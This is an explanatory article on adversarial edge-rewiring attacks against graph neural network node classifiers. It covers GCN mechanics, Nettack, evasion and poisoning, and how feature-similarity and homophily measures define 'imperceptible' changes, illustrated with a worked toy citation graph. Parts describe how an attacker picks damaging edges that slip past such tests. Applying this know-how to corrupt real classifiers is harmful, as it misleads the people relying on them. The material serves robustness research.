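# Node similarity and homophily as criteria for imperceptible edge rewiring in attacks on graph neural networks

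## Graph neural networks and attacks that change edges

A graph neural network (GNN) classifies the nodes of a graph by repeatedly combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. The edges determine which nodes are neighbours, so an attacker who can alter edges can change classifications without changing the model or any node's features. The attacker usually aims to change the classification of one target node, and also wants the altered graph to look ordinary. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented what they called the first study of such attacks on graphs whose nodes have features. Their method, Nettack, is still a standard point of comparison.

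### Node classification on a citation network

The usual example is a citation network, in which each node is a paper and an edge joins two papers when one cites the other. Each paper has a label, which is its topic, and a feature vector, which in the simplest case is a row of ones and zeros marking which words occur in it. With $N$ papers and $D$ words, the features form an $N \times D$ matrix $X$. The edges form an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij} = 1$ if papers $i$ and $j$ share an edge and $A_{ij} = 0$ otherwise. Researchers mostly ignore the direction of citations, which makes $A$ symmetric.

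In node classification the modeller knows the topics of a few papers and has to predict the rest. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, about 5 per cent of the nodes in one of their graphs, together with the features and edges of all papers. Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), has become one of the most widely used GNNs. One layer of it computes

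$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

$H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers per node after $l$ layers, starting from the features, $H^{(0)} = X$. $W^{(l)}$ is a matrix of weights that the model learns in training and applies to every node alike. $\tilde A = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with an extra edge from each node to itself, so that a node's own numbers also enter the sum. $\tilde D$ is a diagonal matrix whose entry $\tilde D_{ii}$ is the number of edges of node $i$, self-edge included. The function $\sigma$ is usually ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The product $\hat A = \tilde D^{-1/2}\tilde A\tilde D^{-1/2}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and its effect is easier to follow for a single node $i$:

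$$h_i^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\sum_{j \in \mathcal N(i)\cup\{i\}} \frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\; h_j^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right).$$

Here $\mathcal N(i)$ is the set of neighbours of $i$, and $\tilde d_i$ means $\tilde D_{ii}$. The layer takes a weighted sum of the rows of node $i$ and its neighbours, and a neighbour gets less weight the more edges it or node $i$ has.

Kipf and Welling stacked two such layers, $Z = \mathrm{softmax}(\hat A\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\hat A X W^{(0)})\,W^{(1)})$, where softmax turns each final row into probabilities and $Z_{vc}$ is the probability that node $v$ belongs to class $c$. After $k$ rounds of combining, a node has taken in information from everything within $k$ steps (Bahi, 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*), so two layers reach two steps. According to Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks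 and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, two layers remain the most common choice because deeper GCNs tend to over-smooth, making the rows of different nodes too alike.

The GCN gets much of its accuracy from edges, so false edges can reduce that accuracy considerably. In Kipf and Welling's comparison on the Cora citation network, a network that used only the features classified 55.1 per cent of test papers correctly, while the GCN, which also used the edges, classified 81.5 per cent correctly. On the Citeseer network, the figures were 46.5 and 70.3 per cent.

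### Why one edge can change a classification

Suppose the target is a paper on neural networks with two edges, both to other papers on neural networks, and each of those papers also has two edges. With self-edges included, all three nodes have $\tilde d = 3$, so each enters the target's sum with weight $1/3$, and the features of all three point to the right topic. The attacker now adds an edge from the target to a paper on learning theory that had one edge before. The target's $\tilde d$ rises to 4 and the new neighbour's to 3. The new neighbour enters with weight $1/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.29$, the same as each old neighbour, while the target's own weight falls to $0.25$. About a quarter of the total weight now comes from a paper on the wrong topic. The second layer adds to the effect because the new neighbour's row then also contains the features of its own neighbours. If the original classification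 was close, the added edge can change it.

Deleting an edge to a neighbour on the right topic also pushes the prediction away from the right class, because it removes support for that class and raises the weight of whatever remains. But if the target had fifty neighbours on the right topic, an added edge would carry only about 2 per cent of the weight.

Measurements agree with this arithmetic. In *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) re-ran seven attacks under one protocol, with victim models tuned as a practitioner would tune them. Each run targeted 50 correctly classified nodes: ten each with the highest degree (number of edges), the lowest degree, the most confident classification and the least confident one, and ten chosen at random. With a single edge change on Cora, six of the attacks had an attack success rate (ASR, the share of initially correct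 targets that the model misclassifies after the attack) of between 26 and 32 per cent against a trained GCN. The seventh, a baseline that takes little compute and picks edges by degree and features without using any model, reached 13 per cent.

High-degree nodes were much more robust. Their misclassification rates were between 5 and 28 per cent even without a defence, in a test where the victim model trained on the altered graph. Most attack papers have selected target nodes as Zügner and colleagues did in 2018 (ten classified with high confidence, ten with low confidence and twenty chosen at random). Ngo and colleagues argue that this selection under-represents high-degree nodes and so inflates the success rates reported.

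### The attack as an optimisation problem

An attacker who must also stay unnoticed faces two limits. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, write both into their statement of the problem. For a single target node $v$ of class $y$, with changes to edges only and with the objective that Zügner and colleagues use, it becomes

$$\max_{A'}\;\max_{c \neq y}\;\Bigl[\ln Z_{v,c}(A') - \ln Z_{v,y}(A')\Bigr] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i<j}\bigl|A'_{ij}-A_{ij}\bigr| \le \Delta, \qquad U(G' \mid G) \le \delta.$$

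Here $A'$ is the adjacency matrix after the attack, $G$ is the original graph and $G'$ is the altered one. The expression in brackets is positive when the model gives the most likely wrong class a higher probability than the right class, and so misclassifies the target. The budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of edge changes the attacker may make. The noticeability measure $U$ grows as the altered graph departs from the original in some chosen respect, and $\delta$ is the largest value of $U$ the attacker will accept. If $\delta$ is infinite, the attack is limited only by the budget.

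Attacks can also be restricted by which nodes the attacker controls. In a direct attack the attacker edits the target's own edges, while in an influencer attack the attacker edits only other nodes, which affect the target through the network's layers. Zügner and colleagues thought this restriction realistic because an attacker is likely to have access to only a few nodes. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Graphs*, a review by Jin, Li and colleagues (2020), notes that it also makes the attack weaker for the same budget.

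Finding the best attack exactly is infeasible on all but tiny graphs. An edge is either present or absent, so the attacker cannot improve an attack in small steps the way one can with the pixels of an image. On Cora, a direct attack on one node has 2,707 possible single changes, and five changes can combine in roughly $10^{15}$ ways. Nettack uses a greedy search instead. It excludes changes that would break a constraint, scores the rest by their effect on the objective, makes the best one, updates the scores and repeats until the budget runs out. The updates take little compute because changing one edge alters only a few of the terms that affect the target.

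### When the change happens and what the attacker knows

In an evasion attack, the victim model is trained on the clean graph, and the attacker then alters the graph used for prediction while the model's weights stay fixed. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the graph before training, which also changes the weights the model learns. Jin and colleagues cover both in one formula with a condition on the weights, $\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \mathcal L_{\text{train}}(f_\theta(\cdot))$, where the model $f_\theta$ trains on the clean graph $G$ for evasion and the altered graph $G'$ for poisoning. Poisoning is harder to compute because the attacker has to account for how each candidate edge would change the learned weights. Zügner and colleagues still considered it more realistic for citation networks and similar data, where the nodes to classify are already in the graph during training.

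In the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, retraining made the attack more effective against models without a defence, although it might have let them learn to compensate. With one edge change, averaged over three citation networks and four kinds of GNN, Nettack caused 27.8 per cent misclassification without retraining (evasion) and 32.5 per cent with it (poisoning).

Attacks also differ in what they assume the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has the victim's weights, the graph, the features and the labels. A grey-box attacker has the training data and its labels but not the weights. A black-box attacker has neither the weights nor the labels, but under Jin and colleagues' definition can see the graph and the features and query the model for its outputs.

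Grey-box attackers get round the missing weights with a surrogate model, which they train themselves to stand in for the victim. They plan the edge changes against the surrogate and hope that the victim makes the same mistake. The surrogate in Nettack is a two-layer GCN without the ReLU. With that step gone, the two weight matrices merge into a single matrix $W$, and the class scores of all nodes reduce to

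$$\hat A^2 X W.$$

Edge changes do not affect $XW$, so the attacker only has to calculate how they change the target's row of $\hat A^2$, which contains the weight of every node within two steps of the target. Mafi and colleagues (2026) linearise the GCN in the same way for attacks on features.

A surrogate model is useful to an attacker only to the extent that it resembles the victim model. In tests by Ngo and colleagues, PR-BCD, an attack built for large graphs, used a GCN as its surrogate. It beat Nettack in 10 of 15 evasion settings when the victim was also a GCN, but it no longer outperformed FGA, a simple gradient attack, against three other kinds of GNN.

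### Adding, deleting and rewiring

The attacker can add an edge, delete one, or rewire, which means deleting one of a node's edges and adding another so that the node keeps the same number of edges. An addition or a deletion uses one unit of the budget, as measured by the sum in the first constraint above, and a rewiring uses two.

Attacks that can either add or delete edges mostly add them. Jin and colleagues examined Metattack, a poisoning attack meant to lower accuracy across the whole graph, allowing it to change 5 per cent of the edges. On Cora it added 226 edges and deleted 27, and on Citeseer it added 181 and deleted 2. A defender with an older copy of the graph could detect the increase by counting edges.

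Rewiring avoids that trace. The same review describes ReWatt, an early rewiring attack on models that classify whole graphs. ReWatt deletes the edge between nodes $v_1$ and $v_2$ and connects $v_1$ to a node $v_3$ that was two steps away. The total number of edges and the degree of $v_1$ stay the same, but $v_2$ loses an edge and $v_3$ gains one.

### Why "imperceptible" needs a definition

Imperceptibility is fairly clear for images. An attacker limits how much each pixel may change, and anyone can compare the two pictures by eye. Zügner and colleagues explained that this fails for graphs because the smallest possible change is a whole edge and nobody can inspect a large graph by eye. Jo and colleagues add that whether two graphs "look similar" may be vague and subjective in the first place.

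A limit on the number of changed edges is a poor measure of whether an attack is imperceptible. In Cora, where the average node has only four neighbours, adding five edges can more than double a target's neighbourhood, even though each is only about 0.02 per cent of the graph's edges. The limit also treats all edges alike. A citation between two papers on the same problem counts the same as one between papers with no word in common, although a reader checking the reference list would question only the second. Jin and colleagues concluded in 2020 that limiting the number of changes was "definitely not enough" and that the field urgently needed a better measure.

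An attack is therefore "imperceptible", or "unnoticeable" in many papers, only relative to a stated test that does not flag it. Nettack's test requires the graph's degree distribution to stay nearly the same. Other tests measure how similar the two ends of a new edge are, or how well a node still fits its neighbours. An attack can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim of imperceptibility means little without the $U$ and $\delta$ it relies on.

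### The usual test graphs

Most of the evidence comes from a few citation networks. Kipf and Welling give the sizes of the three older ones. Cora has 2,708 papers, 5,429 citation links, 1,433 word features and 7 topics. Citeseer has 3,327 papers, 4,732 links, 3,703 features and 6 topics. Pubmed has 19,717 papers, 44,338 links, 500 features and 3 topics. In all three, linked papers usually share a topic.

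OGBN-Arxiv, a dataset from *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020), has 169,343 computer science papers and 1,166,243 citations between them. The task is to sort the papers into 40 subject areas. Each paper has 128 features, which are the average of the word embeddings (numerical vectors that represent words) in its title and abstract (*A Probabilistic Model for Node Classification in Directed Graphs*, 2025).

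The same dataset name can refer to different graphs in different papers. Zügner and colleagues kept only the largest connected part of Citeseer, with 2,110 nodes, and used Cora-ML, which is a different graph from Cora. Ngo and colleagues count 5,069 edges in Cora, while Kipf and Welling count 5,429, so a budget of 5 per cent of edges allows 253 changes by the first count and 271 by the second.

Graph size is a more serious limitation. On OGBN-Arxiv, Ngo and colleagues could fully evaluate only three of the seven attacks they tested within their 120-hour limit, and one of those was a baseline that needs little computation. The average node in OGBN-Arxiv also has 13.7 edges, compared with about four in Cora, so success rates from the small graphs may not hold for networks with many more edges per node.

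## Measuring how natural an edge looks

A degree test such as Nettack's ignores node features. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability* that shuffling the features among a graph's nodes, with every edge left in place, would preserve the degree distribution but entirely change what the graph means. They also give the example of medical papers, which are unlikely to cite linguistics papers. An attack that links many such pairs produces a citation network that would not occur in practice.

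To catch edges like these, a test has to compare the features or labels of the two nodes each edge joins. Homophily is the tendency of edges to join similar nodes, and Platonov, Babenko and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification*, note that "similar" can refer to features or to labels. Researchers usually measure homophily using labels, but an attacker often has little more than features to work with.

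### An example graph

A small example shows how the measures differ. The target $t$ is a paper in class A that contains words 1, 2 and 3 from a vocabulary of six, written $t = \{1,2,3\}$. It has three neighbours, all in class A: $a = \{1,2,3\}$, $b = \{1,2,4\}$ and $c = \{2,3,5\}$. The attacker plans to delete the edge from $t$ to $b$ and connect $t$ to one of four other papers. Papers $p = \{1,2,6\}$, $s = \{3,5,6\}$ and $q = \{4,5,6\}$ belong to class B, and $r = \{1,3,5\}$ belongs to class A. The nodes $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ have three edges each. The four candidates have two each, so the chosen one will also have three after the rewiring.

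### Feature similarity

The Jaccard index compares two sets. If $S_u$ is the set of words in paper $u$, it is the number of words the two papers share divided by the number of different words they contain between them:

$$J(u,v) = \frac{|S_u \cap S_v|}{|S_u \cup S_v|}.$$

Cosine similarity compares two feature vectors by the angle between them:

$$\cos(x_u, x_v) = \frac{x_u \cdot x_v}{\lVert x_u\rVert\,\lVert x_v\rVert},$$

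where $x_u$ is the row of $X$ that belongs to node $u$. For rows of ones and zeros it reduces to $|S_u \cap S_v| / \sqrt{|S_u|\,|S_v|}$.

The papers $t$ and $p$ share two words and contain four distinct words in total, so their Jaccard index is 0.5 and their cosine is $2/\sqrt{3 \cdot 3} = 2/3$. The values for $r$ are the same. Paper $s$ shares one word with $t$, so its Jaccard index is 0.2 and its cosine is $1/3$. Paper $q$ shares none, so both of its values are zero.

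In the example, the two measures rank the candidates the same way because every paper has three words, but they can disagree when papers have different numbers of words. A paper with the single word $\{1\}$ and one with the words $\{1,2,4,5,6\}$ both have a Jaccard index of $1/3$ with $t$, but their cosines with $t$ are 0.58 and 0.52. The Jaccard index of two sets is never higher than their cosine. A cut-off of 0.5 is therefore stricter for the Jaccard index, and a result for one measure does not carry over to the other.

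Cosine similarity also works for features that are not sets, such as the averaged word embeddings in OGBN-Arxiv. It lies between 0 and 1 for word sets or word counts, but can be negative for embeddings.

### Label homophily

Let $y_u$ be the class of node $u$, $E$ the set of edges and $d_u$ the number of edges of $u$. The label homophily of a graph, and that of a single node, are

$$h = \frac{|\{\{u,v\} \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|}, \qquad h(u) = \frac{|\{v \in \mathcal N(u) : y_v = y_u\}|}{d_u}.$$

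The homophily of a graph, $h$, is the share of its edges that join two nodes of the same class. The homophily of a node, $h(u)$, is the share of its neighbours that belong to its own class. Some papers report the mean of $h(u)$ over all nodes as the homophily of the graph. This mean can differ from $h$ because it gives a node with one edge the same weight as a node with a hundred.

In the example, $h(t)$ is 1 before the attack. Replacing $b$ with any class B paper reduces it to $2/3$, and replacing $b$ with $r$ leaves it at 1.

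A value of $h$ means little unless it is compared with the value expected by chance. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*, note that if edges form at random between classes of equal size, the expected $h$ is one divided by the number of classes. They call a graph homophilous when $h$ is far above that level and heterophilous when it is far below. Unequal classes raise the chance level. If 90 per cent of edge ends belong to one class and 10 per cent to another, random wiring gives an expected $h$ of $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$, so the graph looks strongly homophilous even though its edges are unrelated to its labels.

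Platonov and colleagues recommend a corrected measure, adjusted homophily:

$$h_{\text{adj}} = \frac{h - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2}{1 - \sum_k \bar p(k)^2},$$

where $\bar p(k)$ is the share of all edge ends that belong to nodes of class $k$. It equals 1 when every edge joins nodes of the same class, and it is close to 0 when the edges ignore the labels. In the example with classes of 90 and 10 per cent, a graph with $h = 0.9$ has an adjusted homophily of only 0.44.

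The correction matters when comparing datasets or deciding which graphs count as heterophilous. *AGS-GNN* (2024), a paper on choosing neighbours by their attributes, classifies every graph with an adjusted homophily below 0.5 as heterophilous. A graph with two equal classes and $h = 0.7$ would count as heterophilous under this rule, although most of its edges join nodes of the same class.

For an attack on one graph, the correction matters much less, because the attacker compares the same graph before and after and the chance level hardly changes. Whether the measure covers the whole graph or one node matters more. If the example were part of Cora, which has 5,429 edges, replacing $b$ by $p$ would lower $h$ by about 0.0002 but $h(t)$ by a third. A drop in $h(t)$ does not prove an attack, since the distributions of $h(u)$ plotted in *AGS-GNN* include nodes with mostly unlike neighbours even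 in a homophilous graph.

In a heterophilous graph, an edge between two nodes of the same class may look out of place. Platonov and colleagues give the example of fraudsters, who rarely connect to other fraudsters. Such a graph can still follow strict rules about which classes connect, but a low $h$ does not reveal them. Platonov and colleagues therefore propose a separate measure, label informativeness, for how much information a neighbour's class gives about a node's own class. Strongly heterophilous graphs can be as easy for GNNs as strongly homophilous ones, according to *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (2024).

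### When features and labels disagree

Feature similarity and label homophily often agree, since papers on one topic tend to use the same words, but they can differ for a particular edge. Replacing $b$ by $p$ leaves the mean cosine between $t$ and its neighbours at $(1 + 2/3 + 2/3)/3 = 7/9$, because $p$ shares as many words with $t$ as $b$ did. A test on features therefore detects no change, while a test on labels detects that a third of $t$'s neighbours now belong to the wrong class. If the attacker uses $q$ instead, the mean cosine falls to $5/9$ and both tests detect the change.

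Conversely, a paper in class A that used none of $t$'s words would leave the label homophily unchanged but lower the mean cosine as much as $q$ does. An attacker who wants a class B neighbour that looks natural will look for papers like $p$. These measures don't capture how much each candidate would damage the classification of $t$.

Papers like $p$ are common in at least one standard dataset. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (Ma, Wang and Yan, 2026) reports that in Pubmed, 75.7 per cent of the nodes whose original word features are closest to a given node's have the same label as that node. The remaining quarter or so belong to a different class, even though Pubmed has only three classes.

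### One edge or the whole neighbourhood

Chen and colleagues define two forms of homophily that need features only. The edge-centric homophily of an edge is the similarity of its two ends,

$$h_{(u,v)} = \text{sim}(x_u, x_v),$$

where $\text{sim}$ is usually the cosine. On the benchmark graphs they examined, the values for existing edges followed a roughly bell-shaped distribution. The average over all edges is a measure for the whole graph, which Ma and colleagues call neighbour consistency:

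$$\frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\cos(x_i, x_j)}{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}}.$$

Node-centric homophily compares a node with all its neighbours at once:

$$h_u = \text{sim}(r_u, x_u), \qquad r_u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_u}} \sum_{v \in \mathcal N(u)} \frac{x_v}{\sqrt{d_v}}.$$

Apart from self-edges, $r_u$ is the degree-weighted sum that a GCN layer forms before it applies its learned weights. The factor $1/\sqrt{d_u}$ does not affect the cosine similarity, because it scales $r_u$ without changing its direction.

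Chen and colleagues used features because their attacker does not have all the labels. They preferred the node-centric form because edge-centric homophily ignores the neighbours' degrees and so does not match how GNNs combine features. They also thought edge-centric homophily might be harder to extend to neighbours two or more steps away. The weighted sum in the node-centric form extends the way a GNN does when it adds a layer, but a comparison of two end nodes has no obvious equivalent extension. They thought the two forms otherwise served much the same purpose. Jo and colleagues later adopted the node-centric formula with cosine similarity.

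In the example, all neighbours of $t$ have three edges, so their weights are equal and $r_t$ points in the direction of $a + b + c = (2,3,2,1,1,0)$. Its cosine with $t = (1,1,1,0,0,0)$ is $7/\sqrt{19 \cdot 3} \approx 0.93$. This is well above the mean edge cosine of 0.78 because the words that $t$ shares with its neighbours have entries of 2 or 3 in the sum, while words 4 and 5 have entries of only 1. The table gives every measure after the attacker replaces $b$ with each candidate.

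| Neighbour in place of $b$ | Class | Cosine with $t$ | Jaccard index with $t$ | Label homophily of $t$ | Mean edge cosine of $t$ | Node-centric homophily of $t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $b$ (no change) | A | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| $r$ | A | 0.67 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| $p$ | B | 0.67 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| $s$ | B | 0.33 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| $q$ | B | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

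The class A paper $r$ lowers node-centric homophily, although its cosine with $t$ is the same as that of $b$. This happens because $r$ and $c$ both contain word 5, so a word that $t$ lacks now occurs twice in the sum. Paper $p$ adds word 6, which no other neighbour has, and leaves the homophily unchanged. By this measure, the edge to $p$, which is in the wrong class, looks more natural than the edge to $r$, which is in the right one. Several new neighbours can therefore look less natural together than each edge does by itself.

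The degree weights can also help the attacker. Suppose $q$ were a much-cited paper with twelve edges after the attack instead of three. Its weight in the sum would be halved, and the node-centric homophily of $t$ would be 0.84 instead of 0.75. The edge-centric value would still be zero. This is consistent with Chen and colleagues' argument, since a GCN would also give $q$ less weight. But someone checking a reference list would find the citation just as odd.

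Node-centric homophily is least effective at detecting a single false edge at a node with many edges. If $t$ had fifty neighbours with exactly the same words as $t$, and the attacker replaced one of them with a paper like $q$ of the same degree, the value would fall only from 1 to 0.9998. Chen and colleagues designed the measure for a different attack, in which the attacker adds new nodes and chooses their features. For rewiring between existing nodes, an edge-by-edge comparison is a useful second check.

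An attacker who checks only the target can miss changes in homophily at other nodes. If the two existing neighbours of $q$ have exactly the same words as $q$, adding an edge to $t$ reduces the node-centric homophily of $q$ from 1 to 0.89. The change in degrees has smaller effects further away, because $q$ now counts for a little less in the sums of its other neighbours, and $b$, which lost an edge, counts for a little more in those of its remaining neighbours.

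### What an attacker can compute

In a citation network, the attacker can read the papers and their reference lists, and so can calculate every feature-based measure above. Edges may be harder to obtain in other networks. Ma and colleagues give the example of social networks, where privacy rules often hide complete lists of friends but user names and profile descriptions are fairly easy to collect. An attacker there can still compare any two nodes, but cannot calculate node-centric homophily without knowing a node's neighbours and how many edges each neighbour has.

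Labels are scarcer. With the usual 20 labels per topic, an attacker on Cora knows 140. If these are spread at random, only about 15 of the graph's edges have a known label at both ends, so an attacker who knows only those labels can hardly measure label homophily.

Attackers therefore use their surrogate model to predict the missing labels. *Navigating the Black Box* (2025) describes an attack on graphs of texts in which the surrogate is a two-layer GCN trained with 10 per cent of the true labels. Whenever the surrogate assigns a node to a class with a probability above 0.75, the attacker treats that class as the node's label.

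Predictions are most likely to be wrong for nodes whose features and labels disagree, and these are also the nodes an attacker looks for as candidates. A surrogate could easily put $p$ in class A because $p$ shares words 1 and 2 with $t$. The attacker would then calculate that $h(t)$ stays at 1 after the rewiring, although the true value is $2/3$. GNNs may also overestimate homophily in general, since they mix the features of linked nodes and so tend to put those nodes in the same class.

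This error may not hurt the attacker. A defender usually has few true labels too and has to rely on a model's predictions, which may contain the same mistake. Predicted labels can even describe an attack better than true ones. Zhu and colleagues analysed attacks in terms of edges between nodes of different classes, and at first assumed that the model had correctly classified the node at the other end of the changed edge. That assumption does not always hold on real graphs, and they found that predicted classes explained the attacks whether or not the prediction was right.

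Predicted labels change during the attack, however. Suppose the attacker joins $t$ to $p$, which the model correctly puts in class B, and the attack succeeds in making the model put $t$ in class B as well. Under the clean graph's predictions, $t$ shares a class with its two other neighbors, so its label homophily is $2/3$. Under the new predictions, it shares a class only with $p$, and its label homophily is $1/3$. The edges are the same in both cases, so anyone setting a limit on label homophily has to specify which predictions to use.

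### How the choice of features changes the values

A similarity value depends on how the text is represented as numbers. Pubmed uses TF-IDF instead of ones and zeros, so a word gets more weight the more often it occurs in a paper and less weight the more papers contain it.

A small change in word weights can reverse a ranking. Suppose words 1 and 2 get half the weight of the others because they are so common. The cosine between $t$ and $p$, which share only those two words, falls from 0.67 to 0.33. The cosine between $t$ and $s$, which share the rarer word 3, rises from 0.33 to 0.47, so $s$ now looks like a more natural neighbour of $t$ than $p$ does.

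Language-model embeddings can place two texts close together even if they share no words. Ma and colleagues measured the mean edge cosine of Pubmed with TF-IDF features and with eight kinds of language-model embedding. It was 0.399 with TF-IDF and ranged from 0.674 (Linq-Embed-Mistral) to 0.996 (ModernBert) with the embeddings. A defender who flagged every edge with a cosine below 0.5 would therefore flag a genuine edge of average similarity when using TF-IDF, but not when using any of the eight embeddings.

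A high similarity value does not by itself show that an edge is natural, because how informative the value is depends on the size of the gap between genuine and false edges. Ma and colleagues repeated the measurement after Metattack had changed 20 per cent of the edges. The mean fell to 36.0 per cent with TF-IDF, from 92.7 to 88.2 per cent with the E5-Large model, and only from 99.58 to 99.51 per cent with ModernBert. If all the changes were additions, which is roughly how Metattack behaves, the false edges had an average cosine of about 17 per cent under TF-IDF, about 66 per cent under E5-Large and about 99 per cent under ModernBert. Of the three, E5-Large had the widest gap between genuine and false edges, and ModernBert had almost none.

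Language-model embeddings can also make nodes with similar features more likely to share a label. In the Pubmed count, the share of closest nodes with the same label rose from 75.7 per cent with TF-IDF to 93.4 per cent with E5-Large, so an attacker would find fewer papers like $p$. Part of that gain probably comes from training on the task, because Ma and colleagues fine-tuned E5-Large on each dataset. The three large language models they used without fine-tuning reached 76.2 to 82.7 per cent.

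The attacker may not know which features the defender uses. In Ma and colleagues' setting, the attacker sees the texts and the graph but knows nothing about the victim model. If the attacker chooses an edge because its two nodes have high cosine similarity under word counts, their similarity could still be low under the defender's embeddings.

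## Why damaging edges usually join unlike nodes

A GNN classifies a node partly by averaging over its neighbours, so a new neighbour changes the result most when it differs from the nodes already in the average. An attacker restricted to edges that preserve feature similarity or label homophily therefore gives up many of the most damaging ones. How much this weakens the attack depends on the model, the target's existing neighbours and whether the graph is homophilous.

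### Adding an edge compared with deleting one

*What Does the Gradient Tell When Attacking the Graph Structure* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) explains the preference for unlike nodes using label propagation, a method simpler than a GNN. Label propagation ignores node features and gives each node the most common class among its neighbours. If the target has $n_1$ neighbours of its own class and $n_2$ of another class, with $n_1 > n_2$, the method classifies it correctly with confidence $n_1/(n_1+n_2)$.

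The attacker can add or delete an edge to a node of either class, but only two of these four changes reduce the confidence. One is adding an edge to the other class, and the other is deleting an edge to the target's own class. Liu and colleagues allow edges to have fractional weights and compare a change of size $\delta$ in each case:

$$p_{\text{add}} = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2+\delta}, \qquad p_{\text{del}} = \frac{n_1-\delta}{n_1+n_2-\delta}, \qquad p_{\text{add}} - p_{\text{del}} = \frac{\delta\,(n_2-n_1+\delta)}{(n_1+n_2)^2-\delta^2}.$$

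For small $\delta$ the difference is negative, so the addition reduces confidence more. For a whole edge ($\delta = 1$), this holds whenever $n_1$ exceeds $n_2$ by at least two. If $n_1$ exceeds $n_2$ by only one, the two changes reduce confidence equally.

Suppose the target has three neighbours of its own class and one of another, which gives a confidence of 0.75. Adding an inter-class edge lowers it to $3/5 = 0.60$, and deleting a same-class edge lowers it to $2/3 \approx 0.67$. Rewiring does both and lowers it to $2/4 = 0.50$, but it uses two units of the budget. Two additions or two deletions would also lower it to 0.50.

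Additions become more effective than rewirings or deletions when the neighbourhood is more homophilous. With five neighbours of the target's own class and one of another, two additions lower the confidence from 0.83 to 0.63, one rewiring lowers it to 0.67, and two deletions lower it to 0.75. If all the neighbours share the target's class, as they do for many nodes in a citation network, deleting edges has no effect as long as one remains.

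A fall in confidence does not always change the predicted class, however. Each addition or deletion reduces the lead $n_1 - n_2$ by exactly one, so a tie takes the same number of either. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) contains a similar result for random graphs in which two nodes of the same class are more likely to share an edge than two nodes of different classes. An attacker can change the best possible classifier's prediction on such a graph with the fewest edits by repeatedly connecting the target to nodes of other classes or deleting its edges to nodes of its own class. Neither result implies that an attacker needs fewer additions than deletions.

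### What a gradient-based attack measures

The advantage of additions matters in practice because many attacks choose edges by their effect on the model's confidence. A gradient-based attack treats each entry of the adjacency matrix as a number that can vary continuously. It computes $g_{ij} = \partial \mathcal L / \partial A_{ij}$, the rate at which the attack loss $\mathcal L$ would rise if the entry for nodes $i$ and $j$ rose slightly. The attacker then changes the pair with the largest value of

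$$(1 - 2A_{ij})\,g_{ij}.$$

The factor in brackets is $1$ for a missing edge, which the attacker could add, and $-1$ for an existing edge, which the attacker could delete. As in Nettack's greedy search, the attacker repeats this until the budget runs out.

Under label propagation, confidence falls at a rate of $n_1/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for an addition and $n_2/(n_1+n_2)^2$ for a deletion. With three neighbours of one class ($n_1=3$) and one of the other ($n_2=1$), these rates are 0.19 and 0.06, so the addition looks three times as damaging. But adding a whole edge reduces confidence by 0.15 and deleting one reduces it by 0.08, a ratio of less than two. The gradient exaggerates the advantage of adding over deleting here because it measures only the effect of a very small change.

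Liu and colleagues conclude that on an idealised graph, a gradient-based attack would only add inter-class edges. To check this on Citeseer and Cora-ML, they tracked the label homophily of the whole graph during their own attack. Adding an inter-class edge lowers homophily fastest in a graph where most edges join nodes of the same class. The measured homophily stayed close to the lowest value possible at each step, so the attack used nearly all its budget on such edges.

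The derivation assumes label propagation, not a trained GNN. A GCN's predictions also depend on features, degrees and, in a poisoning attack, retraining. Liu and colleagues mention two more ways their idealised graph differs from real ones: real datasets contain wrong labels, so two nodes with the same label can have very different features, and a limited budget covers only the few edges with the strongest effect.

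Label propagation treats all nodes of a class alike. An attacker can infer from it that the target should be connected to another class, but not which of perhaps two thousand nodes to choose.

### Feature similarity and damage in the example graph

Some of these nodes are more damaging than others because of their features. In the example from the previous section, the target $t = \{1,2,3\}$ has neighbours $a = \{1,2,3\}$, $b = \{1,2,4\}$ and $c = \{2,3,5\}$. The attacker replaces $b$ with $r = \{1,3,5\}$, which belongs to class A like the target, or with one of the class B papers $p = \{1,2,6\}$, $s = \{3,5,6\}$ and $q = \{4,5,6\}$.

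Suppose the model gives words 1 to 3 a score of $-1$ each and words 4 to 6 a score of $+1$ each, and puts a node in class A if its final score is negative. The word scores add up to $-3$ for each of $t$ and $a$, and to $-1$ for each of $b$ and $c$. If one layer averages the scores of a node and its neighbours with equal weight, the score of $t$ is $(-3-3-1-1)/4 = -2$.

The words of $p$ add up to a score of $-1$, the same as $b$'s, so replacing $b$ with $p$ changes nothing. Paper $s$ has a score of $+1$ and moves the target to $-1.5$, while $q$ has a score of $+3$ and moves it to $-1$. Among the class B papers, the less similar the new neighbour is to $t$, the greater the damage. If this were the whole calculation, requiring each new neighbour to be as similar to $t$ as $b$ is would prevent any harm.

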